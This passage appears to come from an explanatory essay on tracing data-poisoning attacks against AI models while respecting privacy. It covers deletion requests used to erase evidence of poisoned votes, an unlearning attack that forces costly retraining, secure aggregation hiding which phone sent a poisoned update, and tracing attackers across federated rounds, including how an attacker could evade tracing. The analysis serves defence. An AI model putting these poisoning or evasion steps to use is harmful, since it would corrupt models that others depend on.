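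An attacker could exploit deletion by casting 200 votes, waiting for the next checkpoint, then closing their accounts and asking the company to erase everything. If the company deletes the records but keeps the model, it destroys the evidence and leaves the poison in place. If it also has to remove the votes' influence, it must either rely on unlearning, with its weaknesses, or pay to retrain the model. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues in which specially designed data makes an unlearning system retrain more often when someone asks to have that data deleted, which can waste the company's money.

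A company can reduce the conflict between provenance and privacy by keeping less data. It could replace account names with random codes, store the key separately, and delete the text of prompts sooner than the record of which checkpoints were trained on each vote. It could also measure the influence of an account's votes before erasing them. The law determines whether the company may keep a coded record after a deletion request, and such a record can still identify someone if the prompt contains their address.

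How long a company needs to keep provenance records depends on how often it updates its model. If it updates every five hours, 30 days of records cover 144 updates. At GPT-4o's pace of about five major updates a year, 30 days of records might not cover even one. A company that updates less often would need to keep personal data for much longer to trace an attack across the same number of versions.

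Secure aggregation, which some phone keyboards use in federated learning, prevents the server from having the most useful record, that of the change each phone proposed. Suppose three phones want to send changes of 1, 2 and 9 to a weight, the last from an attacker. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own. The phones might then send 13, −7 and 6. The total is still 12, so the server can update the model, but it can't tell which phone proposed the 9.

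In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025), Jia, Fang and colleagues propose a way to identify hostile participants after a poisoned model has made a mistake. They report that it worked on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it. But any method that singles out participants needs some information about each of them, which secure aggregation is designed to withhold.

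The server may still know which phones took part in each round. Suppose it draws 1,000 phones at random from 10 million for each round, and the company knows that two rounds contained poison from the same phone. On average, only 0.1 honest phones would be in both rounds, so comparing the two lists would usually identify the attacker's phone. This would fail if the attacker used a different phone each time, or if the poison's effect in a single round was too small to notice.
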